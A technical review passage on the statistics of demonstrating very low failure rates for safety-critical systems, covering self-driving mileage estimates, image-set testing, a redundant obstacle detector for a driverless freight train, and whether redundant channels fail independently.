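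P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first. Anyone who claims more after a shorter test is relying mainly on prior evidence.

One source of such evidence is the development method, but its record is usually short. If a method has succeeded on all ten earlier projects, the same reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next. Repairs help less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time had reached 22 times the estimated mean time to failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th.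 A repair can also add a new fault, and only another long run can show that it hasn't.

They did not conclude that such targets are unreasonable. Even at 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years.

Later writers often cited the 1993 paper as if it had set the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate, typically 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on demand. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they had set no such limit, and called the idea that the same limits apply to every system "absurd". The reliability an engineer can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. A reactor protection program may have only a few lines of code, while air traffic control runs on a huge network of interacting systems.

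### Miles of driving

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) converts the rule into miles for self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, human driving led to 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles a car would have to drive to support three claims, each with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
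|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance in the deaths column, 400 years for the second and about 500 for the third. If one death occurred during the first test, the required distance would rise from 275 million miles to about 435 million. At 25 mph, the death rate for human driving is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. Crashes are common enough to test for, but a low crash rate doesn't establish a low death rate.

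In December 2025, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "silly" on a mailing list for safety engineers. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in the same thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that Kalra and Paddock had asked what a company can show before anyone permits mass operation. Jones's fleet could cover 275 million miles in under six months, but 100,000 unproven cars would have to be on the road first.

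The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change, so strictly speaking, a software update restarts the count. Strigini accepts that this assumption is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that the evidence can't support under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic under real ones.

### A test with labelled images

A developer can test a detector on recorded images instead of waiting for obstacles. If the freight train has two difficult encounters a day, as Gleirscher and colleagues assumed, the 30 million hours for its target contain 2.5 million encounters. The detector has to handle all of them correctly, which would show a miss rate below 1.2 per million encounters. At one minute per encounter, labelling alone would take one person about 21 years of full-time work. By comparison, safe.trAIn's target of a 1% probability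 of failure on demand requires 300 failure-free encounters.

The images have to come from separate encounters. Suppose the team takes 50 frames from each of 50,000 film clips. It has 2.5 million images, but if the detector's errors repeat within a clip, it has only 50,000 independent trials. With a perfect score, the team could show only that the miss rate is below 60 in a million, which is fifty times the target.

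The labels can also be wrong. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the set has 2,500 bad labels. Some of them will make a correct detection look like an error, and someone has to check those. The dangerous cases are those where the labeller and the detector both miss a dark boulder, because the test then records a success. Three such cases in 2.5 million encounters would put the detector at its limit.

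Some detectors fail so often that the length of the test hardly matters. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, compared the leading image classifiers of the time with the integrity levels and found that the classifiers got more than one image in 100 wrong. Such a classifier would probably fail the freight train's test within the first few hundred images. Lohn therefore sees reliability as a bigger obstacle than testing. As detectors improve, the required amount of testing becomes the harder problem.

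### Unfamiliar images and biased samples

Lohn also tested five networks on 1,000 photographs that he had blurred, darkened, partly covered or otherwise degraded, at ten levels of severity. Accuracy mostly declined gradually as severity increased. He suggests a separate kind of integrity level for unfamiliar inputs, which would set a required performance for each degree of unfamiliarity based on how often such inputs occur.

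If 1% of the train's 2.5 million encounters happen in snow, the test set has 25,000 snowy ones. If the detector misses no obstacles in these, the team can conclude only that it misses fewer than 120 in a million in snow, a limit 100 times higher than the overall one. To show the same miss rate in snow as overall, the team would need 2.5 million snowy encounters.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* raises a more basic objection. The 3/p rule requires a random sample, but developers usually collect a certain number of images of each kind from wherever they can find them. The paper uses a formula from survey statistics for the expected squared error of a measured accuracy:

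expected squared error = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here N is the number of images the system could ever encounter, n is the number in the test set, and σ² is the variance of the network's accuracy from image to image, at most 1/4. The correlation ρ measures whether the images in the test set tend to be easier or harder for the network than the rest. In the paper's example, ρ is about 0.1 and the test set contains half of all possible images. The measured accuracy is then typically off by up to 5 percentage points, no better than with a random sample of 100 images. With 10²⁰ possible images, half would be 5 × 10¹⁹, so the paper concludes that nobody will ever have enough test images.

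This example exaggerates the problem, because ρ² can't exceed roughly n/N, so ρ can't be anywhere near 0.1 when the test set is a tiny fraction of all possible images. The example therefore gives no estimate of the error in a real dataset. But the formula shows that the worst-case error is as large for a billion images as for a thousand, since more images don't correct a bias in how the team chose them, such as filming only by day. In one case the paper cites, a non-random survey of 250,000 people was as accurate as a random sample of ten. The paper also reports that image classifiers did much worse on new test sets that researchers had assembled by the original procedure.

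Random samples are possible in some places. A hospital can keep every X-ray it takes in a year and test on a random sample of them, and the result holds for that hospital as long as its X-rays stay similar. A railway could do the same with every encounter on a single line. Neither result automatically carries over to another hospital or line.

### Simulation and the test oracle

Computers have become much faster since 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that very long tests on emulators, which imitate the real hardware, had become feasible. For example, 10,000 emulators that each run a controller 100 times faster than real time would log a million hours of operation every hour, so the 300 million hours for SIL 4 would take less than two weeks.

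Littlewood and Strigini think the main doubt is then about the equipment around the program, including the test oracle, which checks whether each output is right. An oracle that misses one failure in ten at random weakens the result only slightly. But if the oracle's programmers misunderstood the same requirement as the developers, it will accept every failure of that kind, however long the test runs.

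For a learned component, the simulator also has to produce realistic images and traffic. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) proposes a way to check this. In its invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The target is 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises the confidence to 91%. The simulator passes only after its developers improve it and the simulated rate rises to 2.9%.

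This check works because near misses are common. If the event instead happens once in a million scenarios, 500 real ones will almost certainly contain none, and any simulator that also shows none will seem accurate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say confidence in a simulator must also come from the quality of its physical models and its development. To confirm a very low failure rate by direct comparison, the company would have to do the road testing the simulator was meant to replace.

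### Making rare events more common

Manufacturers of physical parts often shorten tests by adding heat or load until the parts fail, then calculate how long the parts would last in normal use. They can do this because they know how heat wears out a part. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* argues that the same calculation can't be made for neural networks because nobody understands well enough why they fail.

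Scenario-based testing concentrates on situations that seem dangerous. Zhao and colleagues compare it with random driving and find that neither always makes the car safer than the other does. Suppose engineers can run 1,000 tests, and the car has a fault in one of 100 types of scenario. If they divide the tests equally among the types, the faulty one gets ten. Random driving would include that type only about once if it makes up 0.1% of real traffic, so scenario-based testing is more likely to find the fault. If the type makes up 10% of traffic, random driving is more likely to find the fault because it would include that type about 100 times.

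After covering every scenario type on a list, engineers still have to calculate how much risk remains. They do this by multiplying the failure rate in each type by how often that type occurs on the road and adding up the results. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Make Full Use of Testing Information*, developed a search that maps the dangerous combinations of conditions within one type of scenario and stops when further tests no longer improve its predictions. Engineers still need traffic data to work out how often the car would fail under those conditions.

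Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated miles needed to estimate a crash rate. The simulator makes dangerous events more frequent, and each resulting crash is given less weight to compensate. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles on the road but once every ten miles in the simulator. Each crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If one in every 100 of these cut-ins causes a crash, the tester sees a crash about every 1,000 simulated miles instead of every million, and the weighted estimate is still correct on average. The method can't correct for events that the simulator never generates.

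Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, build a test of this kind that outside assessors can run without access to the car's software. In *Part II*, they apply it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on simulated city streets. They first checked the simulated human drivers, who crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, close to the 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's crash records. Autoware crashed 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, about 1,000 times as often as the simulated humans, and passed only 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills. During testing, it stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

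This is good evidence that the method finds faults, but weaker evidence that it can confirm a very low crash rate. Autoware crashed about once in 330 miles, so ordinary simulated driving would also have exposed the problem quickly. The comparison with Michigan's records covers crashes of all kinds, while a target for deaths is hundreds of times stricter. The comparison also checks how human drivers behave in the simulator, so it doesn't show that a camera network would make the same errors there as on a real street.

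### Testing the parts in place of the whole

Engineers can also test each part separately and calculate the reliability of the whole. In BMW's blocked-lane example, demonstrating a limit of one failure in two million encounters takes six million failure-free encounters. Demonstrating a limit of one in 2,450 for each of three independent sensor channels takes about 7,350. At 0.02 encounters an hour, the testing time drops from 300 million hours to under 370,000.

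The saving depends entirely on the channels failing independently, and Butler and Finelli show that feasible tests check this poorly. Suppose two programs each fail 10⁻⁵ times an hour. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in a given hour is about 10⁻¹⁰. If they share a weakness, they might fail together 10⁻⁷ times an hour, a thousand times as often. Engineers who ran both programs for 100 years would then have a 92% chance of never seeing them fail together.

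## From errors per image to dangerous failures per hour

Tests on labelled images give an error rate per image, but a SIL for a function in frequent use limits dangerous failures per hour. To convert one into the other, engineers need to know how many images the detector processes in an hour, which errors are dangerous, and whether errors come singly or in long runs.

### A constant error rate per input

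Butler and Finelli worked out the simplest conversion for flight software. If each input has the same chance p of causing a wrong output, and K inputs arrive per hour, the chance of at least one wrong output in t hours is:

P(failure within t hours) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−pKt)

For small probabilities this is almost exactly p × K × t, so the failure rate per hour is p × K. Real-time programs commonly run 10 to 100 times a second. At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour flight has 360,000 inputs, and dividing the flight's limit of 10⁻⁹ by that gives the earlier figure of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. A program that receives one input a minute and has a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour can fail on at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of its inputs.

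The conversion assumes that p stays constant. Butler and Finelli note that if p varies, engineers have to estimate it separately for each moment of the flight, which takes even more testing. The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that a single wrong output makes the whole system fail. Neither assumption suits a camera that sees the same obstacle in many images.

### A detector that gets 1% of images wrong

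Suppose a detector gets 1% of images wrong and processes ten a second. It then makes 360 errors in the 36,000 images it processes each hour, which is 3.6 billion times the freight train's limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Counting every error as a dangerous failure greatly overstates the danger, because on a clear track the detector can only raise false alarms, and when there is an obstacle, it gets another image a tenth of a second after each miss.

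A detector with the same 1% error rate could also miss every obstacle, because most images from a train show clear track. If one test image in 1,000 contains an obstacle, a program that always outputs "no obstacle" is right 99.9% of the time but never detects an obstacle.

Engineers can avoid both mistakes by counting encounters with obstacles:

dangerous failures per hour = encounters per hour × chance of missing the obstacle until it is too late to stop

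Morikawa and Matsubara take a formula from the specification for safety sensors that allows an error probability of L/D per demand, where L is the hourly limit and D is the demand rate, here the number of encounters per hour. For the freight train, L is 10⁻⁷. If every image counts as a demand, the detector may fail on 2.8 × 10⁻¹² of them. If only encounters count, and there are two a day, it may fail on 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of them. The second allowance is 430,000 times the first.

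The specification also lists fixed allowances, from 2.4 × 10⁻³ in its performance class A to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ in class F. Anyone who uses them still has to decide what counts as one demand. If a demand is an encounter, a developer can't compare the allowance directly with an error rate per image.

### Runs of missed images

With the braking figures used earlier, the freight train needs about 1,130 metres to stop from 120 km/h. Suppose the camera can make out an obstacle from 1,300 metres. The train covers the extra 170 metres in about five seconds, so the detector gets 50 images to find the obstacle in time. Suppose also that the detector misses obstacles in 1% of images and that the train has two encounters a day.

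If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the obstacle in all 50 images is 0.01⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If the errors are fully correlated, the detector misses the obstacle either in every image or in none, so the chance of missing it in all 50 is 1%, and the train fails to brake in time about once in 50 days.

Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Successive images show the same object in the same light against nearly the same background, so a miss in one makes a miss in the next more likely. If c is the chance that a miss follows a miss, the chance of missing all 50 images is 0.01 × c⁴⁹:

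| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a run of misses | Chance of missing all 50 images | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.1 seconds | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰² |
| 50% | 0.2 seconds | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 80% | 0.5 seconds | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 90% | 1 second | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 99% | 10 seconds | 6.1 × 10⁻³ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
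| 100% (fully correlated) | The whole encounter | 10⁻² | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

A detector that gets 1% of single images wrong would meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ if its misses last half a second on average, but would exceed it by a factor of almost fifty if they last a full second. Unrelated photographs don't show how long misses last, so developers need to test on video of whole encounters.

This model may still be too optimistic, because it gives every run of misses the same chance of ending at each image. Suppose instead that the detector never recognises one obstacle in 1,000, perhaps a boulder covered in moss, and independently misses the others in 0.9% of images. It still misses obstacles in about 1% of images, but it fails once in 500 days. Practically every failure involves an obstacle it never recognises, so halving the scattered errors would make practically no difference. To meet the limit, the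 developers have to ensure that no more than about one obstacle in 830,000 is of a kind the detector never recognises.

Tracking software can bridge a short gap in detections once it has found an obstacle. It usually waits for several detections before it acts, so that one false alarm doesn't stop the train. If it waits for three in a row, the chance of failure with independent errors rises from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻³¹, which is still negligible. With fully correlated errors the chance stays at 1%, so tracking helps least with long-lasting errors. It can also prolong an error because, as Butler and Finelli point out, a fault can corrupt a program's internal state and affect later outputs. For example, a tracker that has wrongly placed a car on the neighbouring track may keep it there after the detector has located it correctly.

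### The cost of a late detection

So far the example has treated any detection after the first 50 images as a complete failure. In practice, a late detection still lets the vehicle slow down before it hits the obstacle:

speed at impact = √(v² − 2a × distance left)

Here v is the speed before braking and a is the deceleration. The table is for a car that brakes at 8 m/s², with a detector that should first report a stopped vehicle at 60 metres. It leaves out the brakes' reaction time and again uses a rate of ten images a second.

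| Images missed in a row | Car travelling at 100 km/h | Car travelling at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 5 | Hits the vehicle at 21 km/h | Stops in time |
| 10 | Hits it at 58 km/h | Stops in time |
| 20 | Hits it at 95 km/h | Stops in time |

At 100 km/h, the first four misses have no effect and the fifth causes a crash. At 50 km/h, the first 34 have no effect. An error rate per image counts all these misses equally. A better measure multiplies the frequency of each run of misses by the chance that it injures someone, which depends on the speed and distance at the time.

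In recent work on cars, Werling and colleagues (2025) weighted errors in this way by counting the injuries in their blocked-lane simulations. The count depends on how the simulator carries errors from one image to the next. Drawing an independent error for every image would make the detector look almost perfect, as in the first row of the earlier table.

Abbaspour and colleagues (2026) also include such a weight in their targets for road classification, which allow at most one error in 1,000 to lead to an undesired event.

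### The freight-train study

Gleirscher and colleagues carried out the conversion for their driverless freight train, and Peleska, Brüning and colleagues extended it later the same year in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). The train runs on ordinary open lines, where signalling keeps other trains out of its way, so the detector only has to look for obstacles such as cars, people and fallen trees. When it reports one, conventional software slows the train in case the track clears, then stops it if necessary, using the emergency brakes if the obstacle is close. Peleska and colleagues think existing railway standards can cover this software, so they concentrate on the detector.

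One detector would miss far too many obstacles, so the design has six channels in three modules. In each module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes as soon as any module stops reporting a clear track. Apart from equipment faults, an obstacle goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it.

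The researchers modelled a module as a Markov chain, a list of the states it can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. They left the channels' error probabilities as symbols, so that engineers can insert measured values later. The model includes faults in the cameras, the wiring and the voter that combines the channels' answers, but these barely affect the result. If the channels err independently and each misses 4% of obstacles, the calculation is:

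chance that one module misses an obstacle = 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

chance that all three modules miss it = 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹

dangerous failures per hour = 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰

The result is almost 300 times below the limit of 10⁻⁷. A single module would fail 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour. The earlier paper printed 6 × 10⁻⁵ for this rate, which doesn't match its own inputs. Two modules would fail 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, about twice the limit. With three modules, each channel could miss up to 10% of obstacles and the train would still meet the limit.

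The drawback of this design is false alarms, because any one of the six channels can make the train brake. Suppose each channel raises a false alarm on 2% of images of clear track, independently of the others. At least one channel then raises a false alarm on 11% of images, or about once a second at ten images a second. Peleska and colleagues suggest that, once the channels improve, the train could continue if two of the three modules report a clear track. By the same arithmetic, each channel could then miss at most about 2.5% of obstacles. Even so, a usable train would have to confirm alarms over several images, which the model does not include.

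### Testing the network by classes of images

Because the design multiplies six error probabilities, testers only have to confirm an error rate of about 4% for the network. The simplest test is to count misses in n independent images of obstacles. With 99.9% confidence, the true miss rate is below:

measured rate + 1/(2n) + 3.09 × √(measured rate × (1 − measured rate) / n)

For a measured rate of 4% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, this takes about 368,000 images. Peleska and colleagues contrast this number with another group's estimate of 10¹³ images for an error probability of 10⁻¹².

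They are not satisfied with the simple test, however, because a varied set of images to a person may not be varied to the network. A tester could pick a hundred different vehicles and still exercise only a small part of it. They therefore propose a test that uses the network's internal structure:

1. Sort images into classes by calculating how the network's layers transform them. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's answer changing on the way. Correct and incorrect answers go into separate classes.
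2. Test the network on random batches of labelled images, each large enough to contain every known class.
3. Average the miss rate over the batches, and use the variation between batches to set an upper limit.
4. Estimate how common an undiscovered class could be without having appeared in any batch. Add this to the miss rate, as if the network missed every image in that class.

They illustrate the test with invented figures. Ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, give 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed images, making 165 in total, and they assume as many classes of false alarms. If the network misses an obstacle in 2% of images, spread evenly over the classes, each class of misses occurs about once in 8,000 images. A batch needs about 53,000 images on average to contain every class, and 90,000 were always enough in their simulations. Five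 such batches, or 450,000 images, put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 2.1%.

Peleska and colleagues estimate that an undiscovered class could make up at most one image in 100,000, which they consider small enough to neglect. The simpler 3/n rule for failure-free tests gives a similar figure, one in 150,000. Neglecting such a class is reasonable for a single channel that misses 2% anyway, but less reasonable for the whole train. If one encounter in 100,000 involved an obstacle that all six channels miss, this alone would cause 8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, eight times the limit.

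No set of railway obstacle images had been published at the time, so they tested the sorting method on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Digits stood in for obstacles and images of random noise for clear track. The network missed 6 of 60,000 training images (0.01%) and 52 of 10,000 new ones (0.52%). The trial shows that the sorting can be done for a small network, but it gives no evidence about how well a network would detect obstacles such as fallen trees from a moving train.

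### What the result assumes

The figure of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| An obstacle or a badly degraded image turns up twice in 24 hours | The failure rate rises in proportion, and reaches the limit at almost 600 a day |
| Each channel misses 4% of obstacles | Doubling the miss rate makes failures 64 times as frequent |
| Each channel makes one decision per encounter | The model ignores both second chances and runs of errors |
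| All six channels miss obstacles independently | Without this, engineers can't multiply the six probabilities |
| In fog, snow or a sandstorm, at least one channel notices that its images are unusable | Otherwise bad weather could blind several channels without stopping the train |
| SIL 4 development has removed all systematic faults from the hardware and ordinary software | A fault in the final voter could cancel the warnings of all six channels |
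| The test images resemble what the train meets in service | Otherwise the 4% may not apply |

The train would stay within its limit even with nearly 300 times as many encounters, so the demand rate matters much less than the miss rate. A miss rate of 12% per channel, rather than 4%, would put the train over its limit. The evidence for the 4% is weak. It comes from published results on image classification, along with the judgement of railway experts that the model's inputs are plausible. A network may miss 4% of objects in ordinary photographs but far more at a distance of over a kilometre, where a car covers only a few pixels.

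The researchers give each channel one decision per encounter, so they don't have to model errors over time. This is cautious if the 4% holds at the distance where the train must start to brake, because a detector would do as the model predicts if its errors were fully correlated, and better if they varied from image to image.

EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related railway signalling electronics, accepts this use of redundancy only against random hardware faults. Peleska and colleagues conclude that an assessor can't approve the detector under the railway standards alone, and they turn to UL 4600 and ISO 21448, which allow for errors left over from training.

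Peleska and colleagues limit the train to 120 km/h because they found no reliable published failure probabilities for cameras on faster trains. At twice the speed, the train would need roughly four times the distance to stop, about 4.5 kilometres, so the detector would have to recognise much smaller images of the same obstacles. They consider freight and metro trains certifiable with this design, but not high-speed passenger trains. If a train carries dangerous goods such as chemicals, they would keep a driver on board to control or supervise it, because the argument for SIL 3 may not hold.

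## Whether redundant channels fail independently

The driverless freight train meets its limit with channels that each miss 4% of obstacles, because multiplying six small probabilities gives a tiny one. Engineers may multiply them only if the channels fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely. Suppose two alarm clocks each fail one night in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one night in 10,000. But if both run on mains power and power cuts cause half of each clock's failures, both fail about one night in 200. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event, such as a power cut, makes both clocks fail.

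### Three sensors and a vote

BMW's traffic-jam system makes an emergency stop if at least two of its three sensor channels request one. In an example from Werling and colleagues, engineers record 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, in which the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. A record of no misses doesn't prove that the first sensor is perfect, so they estimate each sensor's miss probability as:

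(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This is the average of the miss rates that fit the data, if all rates seemed equally plausible beforehand. It gives about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

That is about one encounter in 91,000. Engineers who tested only the complete system would need roughly 100,000 failure-free encounters to reach the same estimate, so the vote reduces the data they need about a hundredfold.

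Multiplying failure probabilities also magnifies any errors in them. Werling and colleagues later use the same counts for the partly blocked lane, where the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, but print the three probabilities ten times too low. With the printed values, the vote would fail in 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters and seem to meet the limit. With the correct values, it would fail in 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 22 times the limit. The estimate would fall to the limit if the sensors still missed only 0, 1 and 2 vehicles after about 4,700 encounters.

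### A small share of common misses

Suppose some of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects all three. The table uses the average miss rate of 2 in 1,000 and treats the remaining misses as independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Chance that the vote fails | Improvement over one average sensor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 180-fold |
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 150-fold |
| 1% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 65-fold |
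| 5% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 18-fold |
| 10% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10-fold |

With a 10% share, the vote fails 19 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. The 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal this, because there is an 82% chance that they contain no common miss. Engineers would need about 270,000 encounters in which no two sensors miss the same pedestrian to show directly, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such misses is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Checking the assumption therefore takes as much data as testing the whole system, which eliminates the hundredfold saving.

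### How BMW treats dependence

Werling and colleagues assume that redundant channels fail independently only for a first analysis. To make this assumption more plausible, BMW trains the camera, lidar and radar networks on separate datasets and checks the shared training tools for errors. Separate datasets can still have the same gaps. If two datasets both lack overturned trailers, the networks trained on them may both fail to recognise one.

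Different sensors can also have the same weakness. Radar and lidar software both sometimes fail to distinguish a stationary object from the background, so they are more likely to miss one together. The vehicle in the blocked lane is stationary, so Werling and colleagues estimate each channel's performance for that scenario alone. An average over all traffic would hide the problem, because most other vehicles are moving.

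Within a scenario, engineers use a test track to vary conditions such as speed, rain and the angle of the stopped vehicle, and record the distance at which each channel detects the vehicle. A condition that affects several channels belongs in the model even when its effect on each is weak. In the blocked-lane example, higher speed shortened the detection distance of all three channels. The simulation includes this effect, and the car starts to brake at the middle of the three distances. The vote gives no protection against the effect of speed, because the middle distance shortens when all three do.

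The known conditions explained only about half of the variation in the logarithm of one sensor's detection distance. The simulation treats the rest as independent noise. If some of it comes from a cause that affects two sensors, such as spray from a truck, the simulation will underestimate how often both detect the vehicle late. Werling and colleagues describe a way to model such leftover correlations, but their example is a single camera whose position and speed errors are correlated.

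Outright misses are harder to model because they are rare. If engineers know a common cause, they can split the data by it and estimate the miss rates separately. Standard models also exist for unknown common causes, but Werling and colleagues note that rare failures provide little data for estimating how strong the dependence is. They do not report how often two of BMW's networks missed the same vehicle, so their argument for near-independence is based on the design.

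### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known experiment on independence used ordinary programs. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Supporters hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

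The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been run on several million.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a shared teacher or classroom doesn't explain the result. One program from Virginia failed in 71 cases, and two programs from California failed in every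 one of those 71.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, others considered only one of the two angles at which they do. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

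They caution that the result may not hold for other applications. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. Butler and Finelli report that experiments by other researchers confirmed the main finding, although all of these experiments drew some debate. The question is topical again because, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. If one model writes all the versions, that model is a possible common cause of failure.

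Redundancy can still improve reliability when channels do not fail independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point out that Knight and Leveson's data show a considerable benefit on average, and that Airbus flight controls with diverse software have flown for many years, apparently without a critical failure. But engineers lack a way to tell how much a particular system gains.

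### Inputs that are hard for every channel

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review the theory behind these results, which starts from the set of inputs on which each program fails. Two programs fail together when an input belongs to both sets. The size of each set doesn't determine how much they overlap, and the overlap is large if the same inputs are difficult for both programs. Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula:

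chance that both fail = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The difficulty θ of an input is the chance that a program developed in a given way fails on it. The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other, and zero if there is no such tendency.

Suppose that a camera network misses 10% of pedestrians at dusk and 0.1% otherwise, and that 1% of encounters happen at dusk, so it misses 0.2% overall. A second camera network has the same miss rates, and the two err independently at any light level. Multiplying the overall rates gives 4 encounters per million in which both miss the same pedestrian. The true figure is 101 per million, because almost all the joint misses happen at dusk.

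A lidar that replaces the second camera might miss 10% of pedestrians in heavy spray and 0.1% otherwise. If spray also accounts for 1% of encounters and never coincides with dusk, both sensors miss the same pedestrian in only 3 encounters per million. This is slightly fewer than independence predicts, because each sensor works well in the condition that impairs the other. Combining different kinds of sensor therefore matters more than training two networks on different photographs. The advantage shrinks if some condition, such as dense fog, is hard for both.

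### What a test of overlap can show

Butler and Finelli calculate how much the rate of joint failures depends on independence when individual failures are rare. In their example, three programs control an aircraft, each runs once a second, and each gives a wrong output once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more fail together about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. If nothing is known about how their failures overlap, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² an hour. An experiment can show that unreliable programs fail together more often than independence would predict, but no feasible test can confirm independence for programs as reliable as these.

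Neural networks are easier to study because they make more errors. If two of the freight train's channels each miss 4% of obstacles independently, both should miss the same obstacle in about 16 of 10,000 encounters. If a test finds 80 such joint misses, the channels clearly share weaknesses. Developers who want to multiply miss rates should publish the number of joint misses along with the rates, broken down by weather, light and type of obstacle.

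Even if every pair of channels tests well, all six may not be independent. Suppose one obstacle in 10,000 is of a kind that every channel misses. Each pair would then have about 17 joint misses in 10,000 encounters instead of 16, a difference too small to detect in a test of that size. But the train would fail to brake for at least one obstacle in 10,000, which at two encounters a day is 83 times its limit. To rule this out by testing, engineers would have to record what all six channels do in millions of encounters, which is the test the redundant design was supposed to avoid.

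### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without knowing the overlap. Their method came out of the assessment of the Sizewell B reactor, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and might have no design faults at all. For such a pair:

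chance that the system fails on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B

Here p_A is still the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand, but p_B is now the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that could make it fail. If the simple channel is perfect, the system never fails. If it is imperfect, the analysis assumes the worst case, in which it fails every time the complex channel does. The two probabilities can be multiplied because knowing that the simple channel has a fault does not change the chance that the complex channel will fail on a particular demand. The result holds even if the same demands are hard for both channels.

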